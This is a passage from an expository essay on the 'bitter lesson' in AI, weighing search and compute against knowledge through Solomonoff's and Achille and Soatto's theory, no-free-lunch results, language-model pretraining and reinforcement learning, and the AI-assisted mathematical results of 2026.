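Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory behind universal search, saw how a machine could reduce the exponential factor. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote in the 1980s (Solomonoff, 2013), starts with a gambling house. Every bet has the same prize, but the bets differ in price and chance of winning, and a gambler can make each only once. To spend as little as possible before winning, the gambler should start with the bet that offers the most chance per dollar. A 10% chance for $1 should come before a 50% chance for $10, because that order costs $10 on average and the reverse costs $10.50.

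If a searcher assigns each candidate a probability *p* of being right, and generating and testing that candidate takes time *t*, then trying candidates roughly in order of *t*/*p*, lowest first, finds the right one in about that candidate's *t*/*p*. (Solomonoff's bound is twice that.) Universal search is the case in which a program of ℓ bits has a probability of 2^−ℓ. Faster computers, the improvement Sutton emphasises, speed up a search by reducing *t*, and knowledge speeds it up by raising the right candidate's *p*.

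One of Solomonoff's examples shows how knowledge shortens a search. A machine is given lines such as "35, 41, + : 76" and must find the short program that turns the left side into the right. It has seven symbols, three for the items on the left and four for the arithmetic operations. The correct program here is "first item, second item, add". If all symbols are equally likely, its probability is 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7, or one in 343. After many such examples, the machine has learned that the first symbol is nearly always "first item", the second is nearly always "second item", and the last depends on the sign. The probability of the correct program is then close to one, and the search is about 343 times shorter.

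Solomonoff wanted a machine to do this with every problem it solved. It would look for regularities in its solutions and give the useful pieces short codes, making them more probable the next time. His *Abstracts of Selected Publications* describes a "Baby Machine" that starts with a very good learning algorithm and little knowledge of particular problems, and works up from easy problems to hard ones. This is close to the kind of agent Sutton asks for. Solomonoff also notes that faster computers allow bigger jumps from one problem to the next, so in his scheme compute and knowledge help each other.

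Getting existing human knowledge into the probabilities was harder. Solomonoff compared it to building an expert system, in which programmers translate a specialist's knowledge into rules. Methods that relied on this sort of work later lost to general search and learning in Sutton's four cases.

Language models offer a way round it, because they learn their probabilities from what people have written. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend the theory to them. A model that reasons step by step gives each possible next step a probability, and so gives one to every complete chain of reasoning. Let h be a chain that solves the problem, T(h) its length, and ℓ(h) the number of bits needed to specify it, which is −log₂ of its probability. Finding h takes about T(h) × 2^ℓ(h). If the model has learned from data D, the description shrinks to ℓ(h|D). Dividing the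 old search time by the new one gives

speed-up = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D))

The exponent is the information that the data share with the solution, written I(h:D), so

log₂(speed-up) = I(h:D)

The greatest possible speed-up comes from an ideal learner that finds every regularity in the data. A real model finds only some of them.

A mathematician's stock of theorems works this way. Once a long argument has a name, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new proof can use it in a few symbols. Proofs that rely on it become shorter, so a searcher finds them sooner.

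Lucky guesses are not an exception to the formula. Suppose a searcher is looking for a 20-bit key and guesses the first ten bits at random. It then has only 1,024 keys left to try instead of about a million, but the guess is right only once in 1,024 attempts. Achille and Soatto therefore measure time as the length of a run divided by its probability, which comes to about a million with or without the guess.

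The formula applies equally whether the data is what a model trained on, a document it looks up or a hint in the request. Ten useful bits in a hint cut the search about 1,000-fold, and a complete plan leaves only the time needed to carry it out. But only bits that bear on the solution shorten the search, so a library may hold trillions of bits and none that help with a given problem.

### Bits against hardware

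Each useful bit halves the search, so it is worth one doubling of compute. Ten bits cut the search by a factor of 1,024, and 60 bits cut it by a factor of about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. If compute doubles every two years, a rival that relies on hardware alone needs 20 years to match ten bits and 120 years to match 60.

The wait depends on how fast compute grows. The table also uses two growth rates from Genewein and colleagues: 1.5-fold a year for the compute a dollar buys, and fourfold a year for the compute used in the largest training runs.

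| Useful bits | Search shorter by a factor of | Years if compute doubles every two years | Years at 1.5-fold a year | Years at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 17 | 5 |
| 25 | 34 million | 50 | 43 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 120 | 103 | 30 |

DENDRAL's rules and measurements, which reduced 43 million candidate molecules to one, supplied about 25 bits.

A rich rival can make up a ten-bit lead without waiting, by running a thousand computers instead of one, because a search through separate candidates is easy to divide up. Making up sixty bits this way would take about 10¹⁸ computers, which nobody can buy. But a rival can also gain bits by learning, and the long waits in the table apply only to a searcher that learns nothing. AlphaGo Zero, for example, took less than a day to overtake the network trained on human games.

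They also assume that the searcher learns only whether each trial has succeeded. Many blind searches get more feedback than that. If a lock with a 60-bit combination only opens or stays shut, a blind searcher may need 10¹⁸ attempts. If a second lock also shows how many bits are right, 61 attempts are enough to work out the combination. The searcher makes one initial guess, then flips each bit in turn and keeps the change if the score goes up. Natural selection and other methods that keep what works depend on graded scores of this kind. Knowing all 60 bits in advance therefore saves only 60 attempts on the second lock, compared with as many as 10¹⁸ on the first. Most real problems lie somewhere between the two, which is one reason the bits of knowledge in a system don't translate directly into a measured speed-up.

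### Head starts and plateaus

Faster computers help a knowledgeable searcher too. Suppose a blind search would take 1,024 years on today's computers, and a searcher with ten useful bits needs one year. Twenty years later, computers are 1,024 times faster, so the blind search takes one year and the knowledgeable one takes less than nine hours. After another 20 years at the same rate, the blind search takes less than nine hours and the knowledgeable one about 30 seconds. The blind search remains 20 years behind, and the knowledgeable one is still 1,024 times faster.

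As compute grows, the lead may still stop mattering on any one problem, because few people will care whether it takes nine hours or 30 seconds. Someone who looks back at a problem that used to be hard will see that brute force eventually solved it, and may conclude that the knowledge was a waste of effort. But the advantage remains on problems at the limit of what anyone can solve. However fast computers become, if both searchers get a year of computing, the one with the knowledge can solve problems that are ten bits harder.

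A plateau does destroy a lead. Suppose engineers use a rule of thumb that confines their search to one family of designs. The rule makes the search a thousand times faster, but the best design in the family scores 90, and designs outside it score up to 100. The engineers reach 90 long before a blind searcher does. After that, more compute can't improve their result, but the blind searcher can use it to overtake them. The convolutional networks in the invented vision example hit their floor in the same way.

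In Solomonoff's formula, the engineers have given every design outside the family a probability of zero, which makes *t*/*p* infinite, so the search never reaches those designs and progress plateaus. If they instead used their experience only to set odds, and it misled them into making the right answer 32 times less probable, the search would take 32 times as long, a loss of five bits, but it would still succeed.

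A searcher can also limit the delay. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a system that splits its time between programs that reuse earlier solutions and programs that start afresh. If the split is equal, bad experience can at most double the length of the search, while good experience can shorten it enormously. AlphaGo Zero takes a similar precaution by adding random noise to its priors. Handwritten rules exclude possibilities altogether more often than neural networks that output probabilities, which seldom give anything exactly zero. But a network can still rank the right answer so low that the search never reaches it, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones suggests.

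Another advantage of learned knowledge is that it can grow. Whether it grows without limit depends on where the data come from. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the complexity of the source, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. If a simple process generates all the problems, a learner soon knows everything about that process. More data then don't increase the speed-up, though the learner keeps the speed-up it already has.

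Human writing seems to be a richer source. Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, says that the information one stretch of text shares with the next grows in proportion to *n*^β, where *n* is the length of each stretch and β is about 0.8. Achille and Soatto illustrate this with an imaginary world that contains infinitely many fixed facts. Texts mention a few of them constantly and most of them very rarely, and a fact adds information only the first time it appears. With β at 0.8, ten times as much text contains about 6.3 times as many different facts, so more text always adds new facts, but at a falling rate.

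On this assumption, the possible speed-up also grows with the difficulty of the problem. The number of bits saved can approach T(h)^β, so doubling the length of the solution multiplies the possible saving in bits by about 1.7. The speed-up is small for short solutions because brute force would find them quickly anyway.

This is good evidence that learned knowledge need not plateau the way handwritten rules did, but weaker evidence about research. That's because Hilberg's law describes how much text has in common with more text, and an unsolved problem may depend on facts that nobody has written down. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that their result assumes past and future problems come from the same source, and that this isn't true in practice.

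### Where knowledge saves little

Some problems share nothing with earlier ones. For example, someone who has read every book has no better chance than anyone else of guessing a randomly generated encryption key. Achille and Soatto show that learning would also be nearly useless if solutions came from a process that favoured short programs, because each solution would tend to be simple but unrelated to the others. Experience helps because real problems reuse the same parts, which simplicity alone doesn't guarantee.

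Their theorem also requires a way to check answers. Tests can check a program, and a proof checker can check a proof, but nothing comparable exists for speech recognition or for most decisions in business or politics. On those problems, a blind search has no way to tell when to stop. Knowledge is needed to recognise a good answer as well as to find one, so the formula probably understates its value. The formula also counts only computing time, leaving out the time and money needed for trials in the physical world.

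With unlimited compute, knowledge would be worthless for any problem with a checker, as it would be for a chess program that could search to the end of every game. Achille and Soatto call a system that solves everything by brute force a "savant". With a limited budget, the number of bits it needs is

log₂(steps a blind search would take / steps available)

If a blind search needs 2⁶⁰ steps and the budget is 2⁴⁰, the system must learn 20 bits. If the budget grows to 2⁵⁰, it needs only 10. For any fixed problem, each doubling of the budget therefore replaces one bit of knowledge, and this is the part of the bitter lesson that the mathematics supports most directly. Achille and Soatto expect that models with ever larger budgets could learn less, unless their training penalises them for taking a long time.

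### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that moves towards higher scores is on average no better at finding the highest one than a method that moves towards lower scores or one that chooses at random. The theorem compares methods after they have tried the same number of different candidates, regardless of computing time.

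A small case shows why. Suppose there are three boxes, and each may or may not contain a prize. That gives eight possible arrangements. The first box you open, whichever it is, contains a prize in four of them. In two more, you find your first prize in the second box you open, and in one, you find it in the third. The last arrangement has no prize. These numbers stay the same even if you let the contents of one box decide which to open next. Among the arrangements that fit what you have seen so far, an unopened box is full exactly as often as it is empty, so you learn nothing about the rest from the boxes you have opened.

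Arguments that use the theorem against either side fail because they count every conceivable problem as equally likely. One argument is that if no method is best overall, perhaps every field needs its own specially designed system, and Sutton is wrong to trust general methods. Another is that perhaps an AI that searches well in some fields must search badly in others, and so can't have a general edge.

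Wolpert and Macready say that no practitioner faces such a mixture of problems. But they add a condition that favours knowledge: a problem's structure justifies choosing one method over another only if someone knows what the structure is and the method reflects it. They describe a method's performance as depending on how well it is aligned with the problems it is applied to. Decades of research on the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, have produced methods aligned with the kinds of routes that researchers care about.

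Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this knowledge can be very general and still help a lot. They discuss the version of the theorem for learning from labelled examples. Nearly all possible data sets are random noise, since fewer than one string of bits in 500 can be compressed by ten bits or more. Real data compress far better than that, so a learner that prefers simple explanations has an advantage on almost anything people would want it to learn.

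Neural networks seem to have this preference even in fields they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks built for vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned patterns that held up on new examples. Language models also favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, even before any training. This supports Sutton's faith in general methods. These methods do rest on an assumption, but it holds across many fields and requires no expertise in any of them.

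Simplicity helps much less with search. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) gave more weight to problems that a short program can generate, instead of weighting all problems equally. Some search methods then do better than others, but this "free lunch" may be small, because the expected number of trials still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whatever the method. Everitt and colleagues caution against reading this result too pessimistically, since the constant of proportionality may be tiny, perhaps as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for some methods.

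The trouble comes from needle-in-a-haystack problems, in which one candidate scores 1 and all the others score 0. Such a problem is simple to describe, but a failed trial rules out only the candidate tried. With a million equally likely candidates, even the best search method needs about 500,000 trials on average. The needle's location takes only about 20 bits to write down, and a searcher that has read those bits needs one trial.

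## Language models: human knowledge acquired by a general method

Language models learn by a general method that has kept improving with compute, which fits Sutton's essay very well. But most of what they learn comes from text that people wrote, which fits badly with his wish for agents that don't contain what we have discovered.

### Learning to predict text

Developers train today's leading models in two main stages. During **pretraining**, a network goes through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it. Its loss on a token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to that token. The loss is two bits if the probability was 25% and one bit if it was 50%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. In the second stage, **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts,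 and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Pretraining improves so predictably with scale that researchers can write down a formula for it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss uses natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. The constant is the part of human writing that no model can predict. The other two terms shrink as compute grows, because more compute allows a larger network and more training text. So far, this matches Sutton's lesson almost exactly.

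The last term in the formula stops shrinking if the text runs out, however large the network becomes. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. If the formula holds that far, the term would then be about 0.04, and ten times as much text would lower it by less than 0.02. More text of the same kind would hardly improve the predictions, so the main limit is knowledge that people have never written down.

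### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton set out his objections in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. A language model learns to imitate what a person would say in a given situation, which Sutton thinks is quite different from learning what will happen if it acts. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, a set of reasonable first guesses that experience can correct. Sutton replied that a guess can be a prior only if there is a truth to check it against, and that a model in conversation has no goal and gets no feedback about the right thing to say. He made a partial exception for mathematics, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof.

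He also objects that the models stop learning when people start using them. A new employee becomes useful by learning how one company works and what its clients like, and nobody could have put all of that into a model's training data. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed use the name "big world hypothesis" for the general idea that the world is so much more complex than any mind that every agent has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

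Sutton's third worry is the data. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge, and that adding more knowledge feels good because it works. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would make them one more case of the bitter lesson. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia, he called them both a positive and a negative example. He said that training on the internet let them scale enormously, but that the internet is finite and will eventually hold them back.

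Many developers hope to get round this limit with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton calls that a big mistake. Javed argues that someone has to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation this way, experts must first work out what it should practise on, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need them. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to build the simulator, compare it with real roads and keep fixing it. That is fair, but it is an objection to the amount of human labour, and it would be much weaker if models learned to design and check their own practice tasks.

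Sutton still places a high value on knowledge acquired in advance, though he would rather a machine had acquired it. He told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones. In the Patel interview he called this copying a huge saving, and more important than learning from people. He also doesn't treat the bitter lesson as a law. When Patel asked whether it would still hold once AIs do the research, he called it an observation about 70 years of history that needn't apply to the next 70.

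### Imitation as a first stage

Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. He borrows a comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The supply is finite, but a civilisation could hardly have gone from water wheels to solar panels without coal. AlphaGo trained on human games and still became superhuman, and Patel suspects that with enough scale, human data stop helping much but do no harm.

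Patel's main argument is that learning from human text gives a model the starting point it needs for reinforcement learning. By 2025, reinforcement learning had taught models to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to write complete working applications. Those tasks have the right and wrong answers that Sutton asks for, and Patel says that nobody could have trained a model on them from scratch. He cares less about whether the model got a "world model" or only a model of people from text than about whether it helps the model learn from ground truth later.

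Text helps so much because it gives a model far more information than a score does. An attempt at a problem may take 10,000 tokens, and a score of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information about it. If a model instead reads 10,000 tokens of text and gives each correct token a 25% chance on average (using the geometric mean), it receives 20,000 bits. Many of those bits only reflect the author's choice of words, but even a small fraction of them is far more than one bit. Patel compares this with how animals learn from everything they see and hear rather than only from rewards. He concedes that language models lack this ability, need far too many examples, and will run out of human data. If language models do lead to human-level AI, he expects the systems they build next to follow Sutton's design.

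Sutton's favourite evidence is the squirrel, which learns about the world without going to school. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doubts that the squirrel supports Sutton's case. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he argues that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can walk soon after birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. Evolution did the learning beforehand and stored the result in the zebra's DNA. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining as a substitute, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution" (quoted in Aronchick's *Ghosts vs. Animals*). He sees the result as a different kind of intelligence, more like a ghost of the people who wrote the text than like an animal. He also says "I'm not sure that it exists" of a single algorithm that learns everything by itself, in an interview excerpted in ishankhire's *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026).

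This is a good objection to the squirrel example. It shows that every successful learner we know of had evolution or a substitute for it, but not that human text is the best substitute.

One argument in the discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* is that a system can keep learning during use even if the model inside it doesn't. For example, a model can keep notes and read them before its next task, using consulted knowledge to make up for its frozen learned knowledge. Javed accepts that this works up to a point, but points out that people can rebuild even basic skills. Patients who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. He doubts that notes could do as much for a network whose parameters never change.

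### R1-Zero

Patel's claim that reinforcement learning needs to start from human text is easiest to examine in a model trained with as little human help as possible after pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, describes such a model, called R1-Zero. Developers usually show a pretrained model many worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek skipped that step for R1-Zero and trained it using only problems, a request to reason before answering, and a program that checked the final answer and the format.

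For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, and training compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right attempts somewhat more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from these attempts.

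On the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of its 64 answers to each question. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back to check its own steps without being shown how.

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, whereas AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, started from random parameters. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Pretraining took about 2.7 million hours of processor time, and the reinforcement learning took about 100,000, or 4% as much. People had also written most of the problems used in the reinforcement learning.

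If DeepSeek had started reinforcement learning from random parameters, it would have had almost no chance of finding a success to learn from. In Go, a player that moves at random wins about half its games against another random player, so learning can begin immediately. But a random language model, choosing among some 129,000 tokens at each step, would produce a particular ten-token answer only about once in 10⁵¹ attempts. Every group of sampled answers would fail, and training would never begin. A fairer baseline might be random guessing among the whole numbers from 0 to 999, the possible AIME answers, which is right once in 1,000 guesses. Pretraining improved on that by a factor of 156, and reinforcement learning by a further factor of 4.6.

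*DeepSeek-R1* also directly compares practice with imitation. DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME. An identical model trained only to imitate solutions written by the finished R1 scored 72.6%. R1 itself, however, had learned much of its skill through practice.

Later "zero" systems removed more of the human contribution. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a model practise on programming puzzles it invented itself, running the code to find the answers and using no human-written problems. This partly answers Javed's complaint about who designs the practice. But the model could not have invented the puzzles if it had not already learned to program from human code.

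### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do, then its abilities come from human text and Sutton is right that they have a ceiling. Researchers test this by allowing many attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt will solve it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

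An invented example with two problems shows how training could raise the usual score while narrowing what a model can do:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A, per attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B, per attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average solved with one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average solved with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 61% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on one science and mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine percentage points higher before the training than after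 it. On the 30 problems of one AIME, a smaller model could solve four before training that it couldn't solve afterwards, and training didn't enable it to solve any new ones. Models that imitated a stronger model, by contrast, did learn to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

Other results from the same year also suggested that the model had these abilities before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek-V3-Base already stopped to reconsider its work before any such training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models with random rewards. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so the training must have brought out habits the model already had. The method failed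 on models from other families, which is a reason not to draw conclusions from Qwen alone.

Counting successes over hundreds of attempts can reward lucky guesses, though. Someone who guesses an AIME answer at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of getting it right at least once. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found that most had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another model to check the reasoning. When they counted only correct answers with correct reasoning, the trained model kept its lead on the AIME even at 1,024 attempts.

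Longer training on more varied tasks also produced different results. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems. It gained 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

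Two experiments with artificial tasks help reconcile these results. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model could then often chain three or more, which a model trained to imitate correct examples of the two-step problems could not do. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled all the data a model was trained on before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added abilities when the problems were hard for the model but not hopeless, and the gains carried over to new settings only if pretraining had included at least a little about those settings.

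So reinforcement learning seems able to build new skills out of pieces that pretraining supplies. There may not be a sharp line between building new skills and making old ones reliable. In principle the original model can write almost any proof, but if it would need 10³⁰ attempts to write a particular one, being able to write it after training is in practice a new skill.

### Starting without human text

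Before founding their companies, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data are close to exhausted as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science. They want agents to learn from their own experience, in one long stream instead of short conversations. These agents would act in the world and take their rewards from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Silver and Sutton also want them to be free to think in ways people don't, and point out that an AI that had learned to reason from human writing 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits.

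Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then produced 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. AlphaProof therefore started with human knowledge and then scaled up, an approach that Sutton told Patel had always turned out badly in practice.

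Silver has since tried to leave out the human stage. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is building what Huang and Lin call a "superlearner" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia, which invested in the company. They describe a system that learns everything from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, and its investors also included Nvidia, Google and a British government fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). It will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors through Google Cloud, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

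There is no published result to judge it by yet. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a 51% chance that the first big result will come from games or simulated environments and a 15% chance that it will come from mathematics or theoretical science. It gives a 22% chance that there will be no such result by the end of 2028.

The team's earlier work shows how hard the task may be. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of the six worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games and reached the top rank of human players in 2019. Versions without human data did far worse, because a random player in StarCraft almost never finds a sensible strategy. Ineffable will have to solve the same problem in settings much less tidy than a game.

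Oak Lab, which Sutton and Javed founded, is less strict about where a system's knowledge comes from. Javed told Sequoia that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a whole network on one new example damages what it already knew. Companies avoid this by collecting examples from many users and training on them together, but that doesn't let one person teach a model something specific.

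Sutton thinks the problem is "totally curable", and proposes two changes to how networks learn:

- **A separate step size for every parameter.** Ordinary training moves all the parameters at a similar pace. In Oak's scheme the network also learns how fast each one should move. Most would hardly change, so a new example would affect only the parts that need it.
- **A supply of fresh units.** A network starts with random connections, and training gradually uses up that variety. *Continual backpropagation*, a method Sutton helped to develop, keeps replacing little-used units with new random ones, and training then finds out which are useful.

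Some evidence supports the second idea. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave image networks a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. A standard network got 89% right on early tasks but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with a single layer. Continual backpropagation prevented the decline. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, and Javed says that existing models would have to be retrained from scratch to benefit. Oak's longer-term goal is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, which Javed admits is impossible with today's memory chips.

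New random units add a small amount of blind search to a learner. Sutton evidently thinks random trials are sometimes useful, but even here training immediately determines which units to keep.

### What the discoveries of 2026 rested on

Silver and Sutton warned that models trained on human data could not go beyond existing human knowledge. Mathematical results from 2026 make that claim hard to maintain. Early in the year, people still usually found the problem, and models simplified and generalised the answer, as Anthropic (2026) observed in a roundup that discussed a new formula in particle physics. By May, an OpenAI model had independently disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry about a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who verified the proof considered it novel. Another OpenAI model solved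 the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, in 88 hours with 10,000 agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

The clearest account of how much these systems owed to people comes from Yuen, whose work one of them extended. His *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a proof in quantum information theory that begins where his own paper stopped. The proof gets past the limits of his approach with techniques that he thinks specialists in two other branches of mathematics probably knew, at least collectively. If so, the system combined existing pieces that nobody had put together, as one would hope from a machine trained on so much human writing. A blind search would have had to invent every piece. Yuen could check that the central step worked, but he couldn't see why anyone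 would have thought of it.

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists also relies on earlier work. The theory describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI asked five outside experts to examine the result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the construction uses earlier work that OpenAI's material does not properly credit.

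They also criticized the theorem for being, at first, slightly too weak to show that the theory in question really was Yang–Mills. A computer had checked the formal proof, so its logic was not in doubt, but the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. A checker can confirm that an answer is correct, but people who understood the physics were still needed to make sure that it answered the right question. OpenAI seems to agree that proofs alone are not enough. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it calls its October results "a form of raw research data" that experts must turn into understanding.

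In November 2026, mathematicians and AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. As with the Erdős and Navier–Stokes problems, the AI started with a question humans had already posed and generations of their partial results, whereas a system without human mathematics would first have had to find the question.

It is often hard to tell whether a model used general knowledge or a specific tip. While OpenAI was working on Navier–Stokes, the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge were drafting their own work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Smithsonian's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that it did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. He says he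 doesn't know whether their drafts were used and isn't accusing anyone. The difference matters for measuring how much human knowledge helps, because a few pages from someone close to the solution can shorten a search more than the rest of the training data.

Anthropic faced a similar question in biology. About 950 copies of its model Claude spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found an unknown set of enzymes that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quotes Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, who called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his colleagues had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had steered the search more than Anthropic implied. In *Did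 Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026), Anthropic answered that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. Even if the agents had no hint, they were searching for enzymes that had already evolved, in databases that biologists had spent decades filling.

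## Language models and blind search on the same tasks

Nobody can count how many useful bits a language model brings to a new problem, so researchers can't use the speed-up formula to determine how much its knowledge helps in practice. A more direct test is to give the same task and budget to a language model and to a blind search, one that uses no knowledge of the field. Several groups ran such tests in 2026. In most of them, people first decided what the blind search could try, and that decision often contained a good deal of knowledge.

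### Tuning a small network

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest of these comparisons. LLMs are large language models, and hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training starts. Each method tried to improve a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each trial trained the model for five minutes and measured its bits per byte, the average number of bits it needs to encode one byte of text it hasn't seen. Lower is better, and Karpathy's settings score about 0.991. Each method got 24 hours of training time on one processor, enough for roughly 300 to 600 trials, and ran three times from different random seeds.

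There were nine methods: four classical optimisers that know nothing about neural networks, four that use a language model, and a hybrid. All but one of them could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers and several learning rates (how far the parameters move at each step). The simplest optimiser, random search, picks every value at random. Two of the others learn from the scores:

- **TPE** (tree-structured Parzen estimator) divides past trials into a good group and the rest. It then tries the settings x with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x), where l(x) is how common x is among the good trials and g(x) is how common it is among the rest. Suppose 12 of the best 20 trials used a learning rate near 0.03, but only 8 of the other 80 did. The ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so TPE tries more values near 0.03.
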